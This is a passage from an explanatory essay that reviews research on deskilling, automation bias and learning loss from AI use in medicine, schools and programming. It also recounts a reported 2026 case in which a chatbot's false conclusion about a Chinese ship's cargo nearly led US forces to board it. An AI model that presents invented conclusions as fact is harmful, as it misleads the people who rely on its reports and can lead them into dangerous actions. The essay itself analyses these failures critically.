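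Trainees who learn with AI may never acquire the unaided skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six endoscopists. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026), which pools five randomised trials, identifies unaided performance after training as the priority for future research.

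The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. A lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists is therefore a reasonable worry, but nobody has yet demonstrated such a loss.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

AI can also mislead doctors whose skills are intact. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, on a standard scale called BI-RADS that grades how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Among the next 40, the researchers made 12 wrong on purpose. The radiologists' own ratings were correct this often:

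| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

News coverage of Vinanzi's interview cited this experiment to show how far people trust AI. Новини.LIVE wrote that the radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time with correct suggestions and less than 20 per cent of the time with wrong ones. The under-20 figure is true only of the inexperienced group. With wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as that group, and the average for all 27 must have been above 20 per cent whatever the group sizes. The press exaggerated a real effect, since even the experts did far worse when the suggestion was wrong.

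The experiment does not show how often this happens in a clinic. Thirty per cent of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and nobody measured how the radiologists would have rated the same images without the suggestions. If the 12 images were unusually hard, some of the errors would have happened anyway. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean missing a cancer. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the supposed AI when it overstated the danger, which could lead to unnecessary tests.

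Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues have since made the missing comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that ten readers examined mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. Among cancers the AI missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked slightly less intently at those images when using AI, with 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47. This difference is small compared with the drop in accuracy, so some readers may have seen the suspicious area and then dismissed it.

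The AI's false alarms did less damage. Readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, up from 21 per cent when they worked alone. However, the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 test cases, so these figures cannot predict its overall effect in a screening programme.

Experience also seems to protect doctors who read brain scans against the AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI gave false alarms, inexperienced readers rated only 23 per cent of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63 per cent without AI. Very experienced readers stayed at 63 per cent. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

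### Separating deskilling from automation bias

Deskilling shows when the tool is absent, and automation bias when it is present and wrong. Researchers can measure both in percentage points of accuracy, but they need different comparisons:

deskilling = unaided accuracy before a period of use − unaided accuracy after it, if lost practice caused the fall

automation bias = unaided accuracy − accuracy on the same cases with wrong advice

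Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 75 of every 100 cancers in a test set. On her first day with an AI, she reads similar cases in which the AI wrongly reports nothing suspicious, and she finds only 45. Her automation bias is 30 percentage points, but she has lost no skill, because she would still find 75 without the AI. Two years later, she works without it again and finds 65. If the cases are equally hard and lack of practice is the cause, she has lost 10 points to deskilling. She could instead have kept her full score alone and still followed bad advice, or lost some skill and become more suspicious of the AI.

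Dratsch's experiment is not evidence of deskilling, because it used a single set of images and did not test whether anyone had become less skilled. The Polish study did test doctors without AI, but it could not establish that lack of practice caused the fall in their performance. The same caution applies to experiments on cognitive surrender.

The two problems might still reinforce each other. If experience helps people reject bad advice, a radiologist who loses skill may become easier to mislead. This is plausible, but the mammography results compare different people with different amounts of training. None of these studies tracked experts over time to see whether they became more trusting as their skills declined.

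The remedies differ as well. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and to schedule regular work with it switched off, as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. Working without AI protects unaided skill but does not necessarily teach doctors to reject a bad suggestion. In comments published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch recommended showing users how probable each AI output is, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. But accountability could backfire. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London told the Science Media Centre that doctors may feel safer agreeing with an AI than having to defend a mistaken decision to overrule it.

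### Benefits and net harm

Many trials have found that AI helps endoscopists find more adenomas. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. However, two recent randomised trials, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* and *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, found no significant improvement in the overall detection rate. Both were run in settings where doctors already did well.

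Whether AI causes net harm to detection depends on how often doctors have to work without it:

net change = (share of examinations with AI × gain with AI) − (share without AI × loss without AI)

Both the gain and the loss must be measured against the doctors' performance before they used AI. Given the 8-point gain in the pooled trials and the 6-point loss in Poland, AI would do net harm only if doctors worked without it in more than 57 per cent of examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors in the trials' control groups may already have suffered some of this loss. If they had lost the full 6 points, the true gain would be only 2 points, and the threshold for net harm would fall to 25 per cent. Zhou was sceptical of the suggestion about the control groups without a closer look at whether the doctors in each one had used AI before.

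Taken at face value, the Polish figures are worse still. After AI was installed, the detection rate fell below its original level both with AI and without it, to about 24 per cent combined. That would already be net harm, but only if the patients before and after were comparable, which is the main point in dispute.

Finding more adenomas is also only a means to preventing cancer. Many of the extra growths doctors find with AI are tiny, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) notes that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths. It also puts the increase in removals of harmless growths at roughly 11 to 39 per cent. A full assessment would weigh the cancers prevented with AI against both the cancers missed without it and the unnecessary procedures.

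The evidence of benefit is stronger for breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported screening with standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. HealthDay (2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, and that interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it. This met the trial's test for being no worse than standard screening, but it does not establish that AI prevented interval cancers.

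According to epocrates, screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, with no increase in false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44 per cent less screen-reading to do. These results include the harm from any wrong AI suggestions that radiologists followed during the trial, so automation bias did not outweigh the benefits of AI in this programme. The trial did not test how well the same radiologists would read without AI after years of using it, and a large cut in their reading means less practice.

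Hospitals would need doctors who can work without AI during an outage. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire told the Science Media Centre that a cyber-attack or IT failure could suddenly remove the AI from doctors who had come to rely on it. Hospitals could postpone many routine colonoscopies until the system was working again. An AI that keeps running with an unnoticed flaw could do more damage, because every hospital using it might miss the same kind of cancer. Tucker raised the possibility of AI making mistakes "at a massive scale" without proper supervision. In breast screening, a rise in interval cancers would eventually expose such a flaw, but the rise could take up to two years to appear.

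## Students and programmers who learn with AI

The endoscopists in the Polish study had decades of practice before they used AI. Many students and programmers now use AI for a task before they have learned to do it alone, so they may never acquire the skill.

To find out whether this happens, researchers have to separate performance from learning. Performance is how well people do while they study, with whatever help they have. Learning is the change that remains once the help has gone. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, defines it as the difference between two tests without the tool:

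learning = unaided ability after a period of study − unaided ability before it

An experiment on AI then compares two amounts of learning:

effect of AI on learning = learning with AI − learning without AI

AI can have a negative effect on learning even when everyone improves. If one pupil gains 10 marks while studying with AI and a similar pupil gains 15 without it, the effect is −5. When researchers assign people to groups at random, the groups start out roughly equal, so researchers need only compare their final scores.

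### A plain chatbot and a tutor that gave hints

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the term's curriculum. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both parts counted towards the pupils' grades.

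Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes used their textbooks and notes. Others had a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, with instructions to act as a tutor. A third group had a version of the same chatbot that held the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The table shows the marks out of 100 for pupils without AI, and how far the other groups differed from them after adjustment for earlier grades and other factors:

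| | Textbook and notes | Plain chatbot | Tutor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4 | +13.7 (48% higher) | +36.1 (127% higher) |
| Exam, without help | 32.1 | −5.4 (17% lower) | −0.4 (no significant difference) |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by almost half but lowered exam scores by about a sixth. The exam loss was 5.4 marks out of 100, with a plausible range of about 1 to 10 based on the standard error. The tutor version produced far better practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores.

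The plain chatbot was also right only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems. The harm to pupils could have come from these errors or from copying answers without thinking. Bastani and colleagues compared problems on which the chatbot made many mistakes with problems on which it made few. Its logical errors, by far the more common type, lowered pupils' practice scores but made no clear difference to how much the chatbot harmed them on the matching exam problems. Most pupils had simply asked for the answer, and the researchers concluded that they were using the chatbot as a crutch, which is the more likely explanation. However, the tutor version differed from the plain one in both accuracy and willingness to give answers, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much of the protection came from withholding answers.

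Pupils who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who used the tutor version wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. Both groups therefore had little reason to change how they studied.

These results come from one school when chatbots were new, and from exams that pupils sat within minutes of practising. In Dolan (2026), *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, cautioned that they had tested a single tool with fairly simple instructions and that the long-term effects needed much more work. The results for the tutor version are also limited because classroom staff made sure that pupils did not open other websites. A pupil at home who gets tired of hints can open a plain chatbot in another tab.

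### Programmers learning a new library

Professionals also have to learn new things. Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* who wrote Python code at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior, although 29 had been coding for at least seven years.

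The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used. It tested whether they could understand the concepts, read code and find bugs, which are skills people need to check AI-written code.

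The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. Researchers reported a 17 per cent reduction in both this trial and the Turkish one, but they calculated it differently. In standard deviations, which compare a gap with the usual spread of scores, the programmers' loss was much larger, at 0.74 compared with about 0.2 for the pupils. With only 26 people in each group, though, the true figure for programmers could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

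AI saved the programmers only about two minutes on average, which could have been chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding bugs. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and learned by fixing them. Unlike the Turkish pupils, the programmers seem to have been partly aware that they learned less with AI, since those without it said they had learned more.

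The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly find bugs or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
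| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked about concepts scored about as well as those who had no AI, and they finished sooner than the people who had AI do their debugging. The two highest scorers also let AI write their code but, unlike the people who handed over everything, they asked about it afterwards. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own way of working. Someone who likes to understand a tool may ask more questions and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway.

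The conditions may have encouraged participants to delegate. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told everyone to work as fast as possible, although participants knew that a quiz would follow. Company deadlines might put similar pressure on junior staff. The assistant was a chat tool, and participants sometimes spent minutes deciding what to ask it. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that write code without such questions to harm learning more, but they did not test any.

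Their pilot studies also showed how hard it is to keep people from using AI. In the first, about 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25 per cent, and the researchers moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

### Performance and persistence after AI is withdrawn

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three larger online experiments with 1,222 people in total. The AI groups worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had the solutions and would supply one if a participant typed "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. The control groups did all the problems without AI. Everyone could skip a problem, and the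 researchers used skipping to measure persistence.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group / control) | Skipped without AI (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The AI groups solved fewer problems in all three experiments, but the gap measured in the first is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could reach three without knowing any maths. This removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people beforehand with easy fractions that everyone did alone. The gap shrank from 17 percentage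 points to 6 but was still statistically significant.

The evidence on persistence is less consistent. The difference in skipping was significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second, which was the largest. Participants also had little reason to persist, because they received the same small payment whether or not their answers were right. Someone who has just seen an AI solve eleven fraction problems may decide that three more are not worth the effort. That would be a change in motivation after 10 or 15 minutes, and it might disappear by the next day. The Polish endoscopists may also have changed their habits without losing their ability.

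In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65 per cent of the problems, compared with 76 per cent for people who had asked for hints. Asking for hints may not explain this gap, because the two groups may have differed to begin with. People who said they had ignored the AI solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the control group, even though neither group had any help from it. Those who ignored the AI were probably more able or more determined from the start, although the easy problems beforehand had not shown this.

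*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite overall result. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, with or without AI, then took tests without it. According to Fan, there were 211 participants, and access to AI raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. A smaller gain remained a week later. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and looking for information, and they enjoyed learning more. The gains lasted for students who used AI to explain things and faded for those who had it write for them.

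These results are compatible with those from Turkey. The Turkish pupils were practising a method that their teacher had already explained, and the chatbot did the practice for them. The undergraduates were gathering facts about a new topic, and AI gave them more time to read. AI may therefore help people acquire information but hinder them in learning a procedure, though no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of learning.

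### Brain recordings of essay writers

In "Your Brain on ChatGPT" (2025), one of the best-known studies of AI and learning, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays, some of them using ChatGPT. According to *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity across brain networks involved in memory, attention and planning. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to recall what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called this reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

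The most important claim for enfeeblement is that ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they later wrote without it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that this finding comes from the last session, which had only 18 participants. That sample is too small to support a general claim about how AI affects the brain.

EEG connectivity measures how closely the signals from different parts of the scalp vary together. It can show that people's brains were working differently during a task, as expected if some were composing sentences and others were editing a chatbot's. It does not measure writing skill, and weaker connectivity is not a sign of damage. The poor recall is easier to interpret, but people may fail to remember a sentence because they never composed it, even if they could still write a good one.

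EEG studies also involve many comparisons. A cap with 32 electrodes has 496 possible pairs, and if researchers tested each pair at the usual 5 per cent threshold, they could expect about 25 positive results by chance alone. They have to correct for this and explain exactly how they did it. In a comment on the MIT paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticised its small sample, EEG methods and inconsistently reported results. They also questioned whether others could reproduce the analysis and said several parts of the procedure were unclear. The MIT experiment is a reason to run a larger one, but the trials that tested people's unaided performance are much better evidence about skill.

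### Effects after weeks and years

Most of the trials tested people almost immediately. An exception is André Barcaui's "ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch" (2025), a randomised trial with 120 undergraduates. According to Fan, he gave them a surprise test 45 days later, and those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. The table compares the delays, with negative numbers where the AI group did worse:

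| Trial | Effect on unaided scores | Time of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | −0.2 standard deviations | Same 90-minute session |
| Shen and Tamkin | −0.74 standard deviations | Minutes after the task |
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | −0.20 standard deviations | Immediately |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | −0.42 standard deviations | Immediately |
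| Contractor and Reyes | +0.27 standard deviations | Immediately, with a smaller gain a week later |
| Barcaui | −11 percentage points | 45 days later |

Barcaui's result suggests that the harm can last for weeks. It does not show that the harm is permanent, because a student who knows less after 45 days may catch up after a few hours of ordinary study.

Records from teaching software cover a longer period but are not experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions over ten years on ALEKS, a maths platform owned by McGraw Hill, which employs some of the researchers. The study compared word problems, which a student can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require work on an interactive graph. After ChatGPT came out, the time college students spent on the word problems fell by 2.8 per cent a quarter, or 26.9 per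 cent over eleven quarters. It fell by 31.3 per cent among high school students and 9.0 per cent among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

This is good evidence that students practise less, which is the first step from everyday offloading to catastrophe. A general change, such as the aftermath of the pandemic, should have affected both kinds of problem. Fan reports that students' later scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones, where some students were probably using AI as well. The fall in supervised scores suggests that students weren't spending less time on problems simply because they had become more efficient.

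Rismanchian and colleagues describe the change as a sign of cognitive surrender across the population. Their data don't establish this, because records of time spent on a problem don't show whether a student checked the AI's answer. FutureEd notes that the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

Researchers could look for a wider effect in international school tests. The best known is PISA, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives to 15-year-olds, most recently in 2025. PISA does not assign pupils to use AI or go without it, so it could not show that AI had caused low scores among heavy users. A fall in a country's average would be even harder to attribute to AI, because so much else changes between rounds.

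### Trials in which AI tutoring helped

AI can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Learners given help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent on maths problems, while those given no help improved by 1.85 per cent. Gains from ChatGPT's help and from help written by human tutors did not differ by a statistically significant amount. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching, in British schools. LearnLM helped pupils correct their misconceptions as well as human tutors working alone did. The researchers measured only immediate effects and recommended that future trials give each pupil one kind of support for several months and use external exams.

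A five-month trial in Taiwan ran alongside a Python course in ten high schools. According to The Hechinger Report, all the students had the same AI tutor, but some received practice problems in a personalised order and others in a fixed one. The personalised order raised scores in an unaided final exam by 0.15 standard deviations. Beginners gained the most, while students who already knew some Python did just as well with the fixed order. All the students had volunteered, and since they all used the AI tutor, the trial can't show whether they learned more than they would have from a teacher and a textbook.

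Learners seem to benefit most when they do the work and the AI responds to it. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised talking to others with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and advised them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. But leaving too much to a beginner can fail. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those who received specific instructions from an AI had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who received only prompts to reflect on it. Many beginners didn't know what to do with the prompts. That trial measured how often students revised, not what they could later do alone.

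Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, usually favour AI. Fan cites one that found an average improvement of 0.7 standard deviations from using ChatGPT, and a more cautious one in maths that found 0.42, with a plausible range of 0.13 to 0.72. The maths meta-analysis also found considerable publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. In a separate review of 56 studies, only 21 per cent met a minimum standard for being large enough to detect an effect. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found that the benefit did not depend significantly on how long students used AI. If the underlying studies were short, like most of the trials above, this finding offers little reassurance about the effects of years of use.

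A more basic problem is that some studies test students while they still have AI. In the Turkish trial, the plain chatbot raised pupils' practice scores by almost half a standard deviation but lowered their exam scores in the same lessons by 0.2. A meta-analysis would therefore record a gain or a loss depending on which scores it used, and an average that mixes the two kinds cannot show whether AI helps people learn.

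### The calculator comparison

Researchers spent decades testing similar fears about pocket calculators. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in schools. They found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and that average pupils often improved. The exception was fourth grade (around age nine or ten), when sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. In 2003 Aimee Ellington reviewed 54 studies and found that pupils' skills improved when calculators were part of both teaching and testing. When pupils took the tests without calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no sign that calculators had hindered their skills.

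This counts against the more alarming predictions about AI. A tool can do part of a task perfectly without destroying the skill, at least when teachers keep teaching it. The fourth-grade result is also consistent with the idea that the danger is greatest while students are still learning a skill.

But a pupil who uses a calculator on a word problem still has to read the problem, choose the calculation and judge whether the result makes sense. A chatbot can do all three. Fan argues that schools adapted to earlier machines by moving pupils on to harder mental work that the machines could not do, and that students can now hand over much of that work too. In a sample of 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, students most often delegated creating and analysing. Nearly half of the conversations were direct requests with little engagement, although this does not show how much students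 learned.

Liu and colleagues add that some skills are worth having even if a machine can replace them, because other skills depend on them. A child who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra and may be unable to learn the mathematics that an engineer needs, whereas an adult who forgets long division loses very little.

Calculators were also easier for teachers to take away for a test. The ALEKS results suggest that supervised tests can still reveal what students have failed to learn with AI, while unsupervised work hides it. This offers some protection in medicine and other professions where people must pass supervised exams before they can practise. But most programmers do not need a licence, and a company that judges them by the code they produce with AI may not notice that they cannot find the bugs in it.

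## The false AI report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. They wrongly believed it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme because of an intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with a chatbot. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September 2026, and Vinanzi soon cited it as a warning of where reliance on AI could lead. The episode also bears on his claim about physical obstacles, because the chatbot's mistake led American forces to launch aircraft.

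### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* relays CNN's account. An analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest from US Special Operations Command Pacific, which is based in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo.

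The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. Commanders treated the report as accurate and began planning to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were already flying and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had relied on AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

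The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* describes the standard report as a document that military officials trust. Before chatbots, a report in the proper format was some evidence that a trained person had worked through the material. AI can now produce the format without that work, so a commander who relies on the format as a sign of quality will be misled.

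### What remains unconfirmed

Everything publicly known about the episode comes from CNN's four anonymous sources. Other outlets' articles, including The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), repeat CNN's report and don't independently confirm it. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific has made an official statement, according to Hindustan Times. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* adds that CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or which chatbot the analyst used. The chatbot may have been a commercial product or one built for the government.

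The accounts also differ on who made the mistake. The Straits Times attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while Hindustan Times and The Maritime Executive attribute it to the chatbot. Both could be right, since the analyst adopted the chatbot's conclusion. The chatbot may have invented nuclear components, or the analyst may have read a cautious answer as a firm one. These are different problems, and only a record of the conversation could show which happened.

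One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and a war would still have required American forces to board the ship, China to respond with force, and neither government to back down. The Maritime Executive's prediction that boarding the ship would have caused a significant diplomatic incident is easier to defend.

### Whether anyone had lost a skill

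The episode would be evidence of deskilling only if the analyst had become worse at reading intelligence without AI, and nobody has reported measuring that. The analyst may have been able to check the manifest but not done so. Automation bias can affect fully trained people, as it did the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions on mammograms.

CNN's sources offered other explanations. According to Știrile ProTV, some longer-serving intelligence officials said AI had put pressure on analysts to produce and distribute intelligence faster. Several sources thought younger analysts in particular were used to these tools and did not question them enough. These are anonymous officials' impressions, some of them about younger colleagues, and they concern deadlines and attitudes more than ability. It would be closer to enfeeblement if young analysts had never learned to work without a chatbot,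 but finding that out would require testing them without one.

The procedures were also weak. Intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was trying to spread the technology quickly, under a strategy Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth released in January 2026 that called for giving leading AI models to three million civilian and military personnel, at every level of classification. A rule that analysts must trace each important claim to the original intercept or document would help both skilled and unskilled analysts, and might have stopped the false report on the first day.

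Intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake long before chatbots. In 1993 American officials wrongly believed that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, and an inspection in a Saudi port found none. The 2026 case therefore cannot show that AI has made analysts worse than their predecessors. That would require comparing how often analysts make such errors with and without AI. AI may well have sped up the error, and one of CNN's sources said that it lets people reach a bad idea faster.

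The ending also counts against the enfeeblement reading. Some officials could still examine the evidence, see that it did not support the conclusion and stop the operation, which nobody would have done in a population that had lost the ability to override its machines. But the check came very late, and caught mistakes are much more likely to become public than unnoticed ones. A source told CNN that this was not the only AI hallucination, or invented result, in the intelligence community since the tools began to spread.

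### How the error reached the physical world

Vinanzi argues that dramatic AI catastrophes would still need people, materials and infrastructure. The US military already had all of these, so the chatbot only had to supply a false reason to act. It did not have to obtain a ship, recruit a crew or get into a protected network, and it had no plan to cause harm.

The need for physical access therefore protects only weakly against catastrophes that governments can already cause, most obviously war. It protects better against an engineered pathogen, because no military command has a trained team waiting to release one on a report's recommendation.

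People were also the last obstacle, and whether they can be one again depends on how independently they check. Suppose, for illustration, that three people review a report in turn and each misses a false claim one time in five. If they check independently, all three will miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of cases. If the second and third accept whatever the first has approved, the claim gets through in 20 per cent of cases. The same happens if all three ask the same chatbot and it repeats its mistake. Several layers of review can therefore protect an organisation no better than one.

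### How often people follow a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured how often people rely on AI without checking it, which a single near miss cannot show. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong but tempting answer comes to mind quickly. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

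Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o while answering the questions. The researchers used hidden instructions to make it give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others. It added a short explanation to each answer. In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it.

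Those with access opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time if it was correct and 79.8 per cent of the time if it was wrong. The table shows how many questions participants answered correctly in the first and third experiments, including questions on which they had access to the chatbot but did not open it:

| Experiment | Without AI | AI correct | AI wrong |
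|---|---|---|---|
| First, in the laboratory | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

To express the size of the gap between correct and wrong advice, Shaw and Nave use Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

With p₁ = 0.710 and p₂ = 0.315, h is 0.81, which is large by the usual convention. Across all three experiments, the odds of a correct answer were about 16 times higher when the AI was correct than when it was wrong.

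People followed the chatbot's wrong advice four times out of five, but that figure overstates the harm. The wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway, and participants without AI got 54 per cent of the questions wrong. The bad advice lowered accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, or 14.3 percentage points. Participants opened the chatbot on 52.8 per cent of those questions. If the advice affected only those who opened it, their accuracy fell by about 14.3 ÷ 0.528 = 27 points. On that rough estimate, in about 27 of every 100 consultations, wrong advice led participants to miss a question they would otherwise have got right. Most of the others who followed it would have been wrong without it.

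The label "cognitive surrender" has a similar problem. When the chatbot was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted a case as surrender if the participant followed its answer, and as cognitive offloading if the participant rejected it and answered correctly. Surrender made up 73.2 per cent of these cases and offloading 19.7 per cent. In the remaining 7.1 per cent, participants rejected the advice but still answered wrongly. However, someone who thought hard, reached the tempting answer alone and then saw the chatbot agree would also count as having surrendered. The experiments show that people's accuracy depended heavily on the AI's accuracy, but they are weaker evidence about how much thinking anyone did.

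Reliance was not irrational either. In the first experiment, average accuracy with access to AI depended on how often the AI was correct:

average accuracy = (share correct × 71.0%) + (share wrong × 31.5%)

This exceeds the unaided score of 45.8 per cent whenever the AI is correct more than about 36 per cent of the time. Even a chatbot that was wrong on half the questions raised the average to about 51 per cent. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a system with a better record can be the best policy. But an average gives every error the same weight, however much harm it does. An analyst could save time on a thousand routine reports by trusting the chatbot and still do more harm than good if the next report is false and leads an armed party to board a foreign ship.

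### Deadlines, rewards and feedback

CNN's sources blamed pressure to work faster. In the second experiment, which tested a similar pressure, Shaw and Nave gave 485 people access to the chatbot and limited about half of them to 30 seconds per question. On one question that everyone answered without AI, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent.

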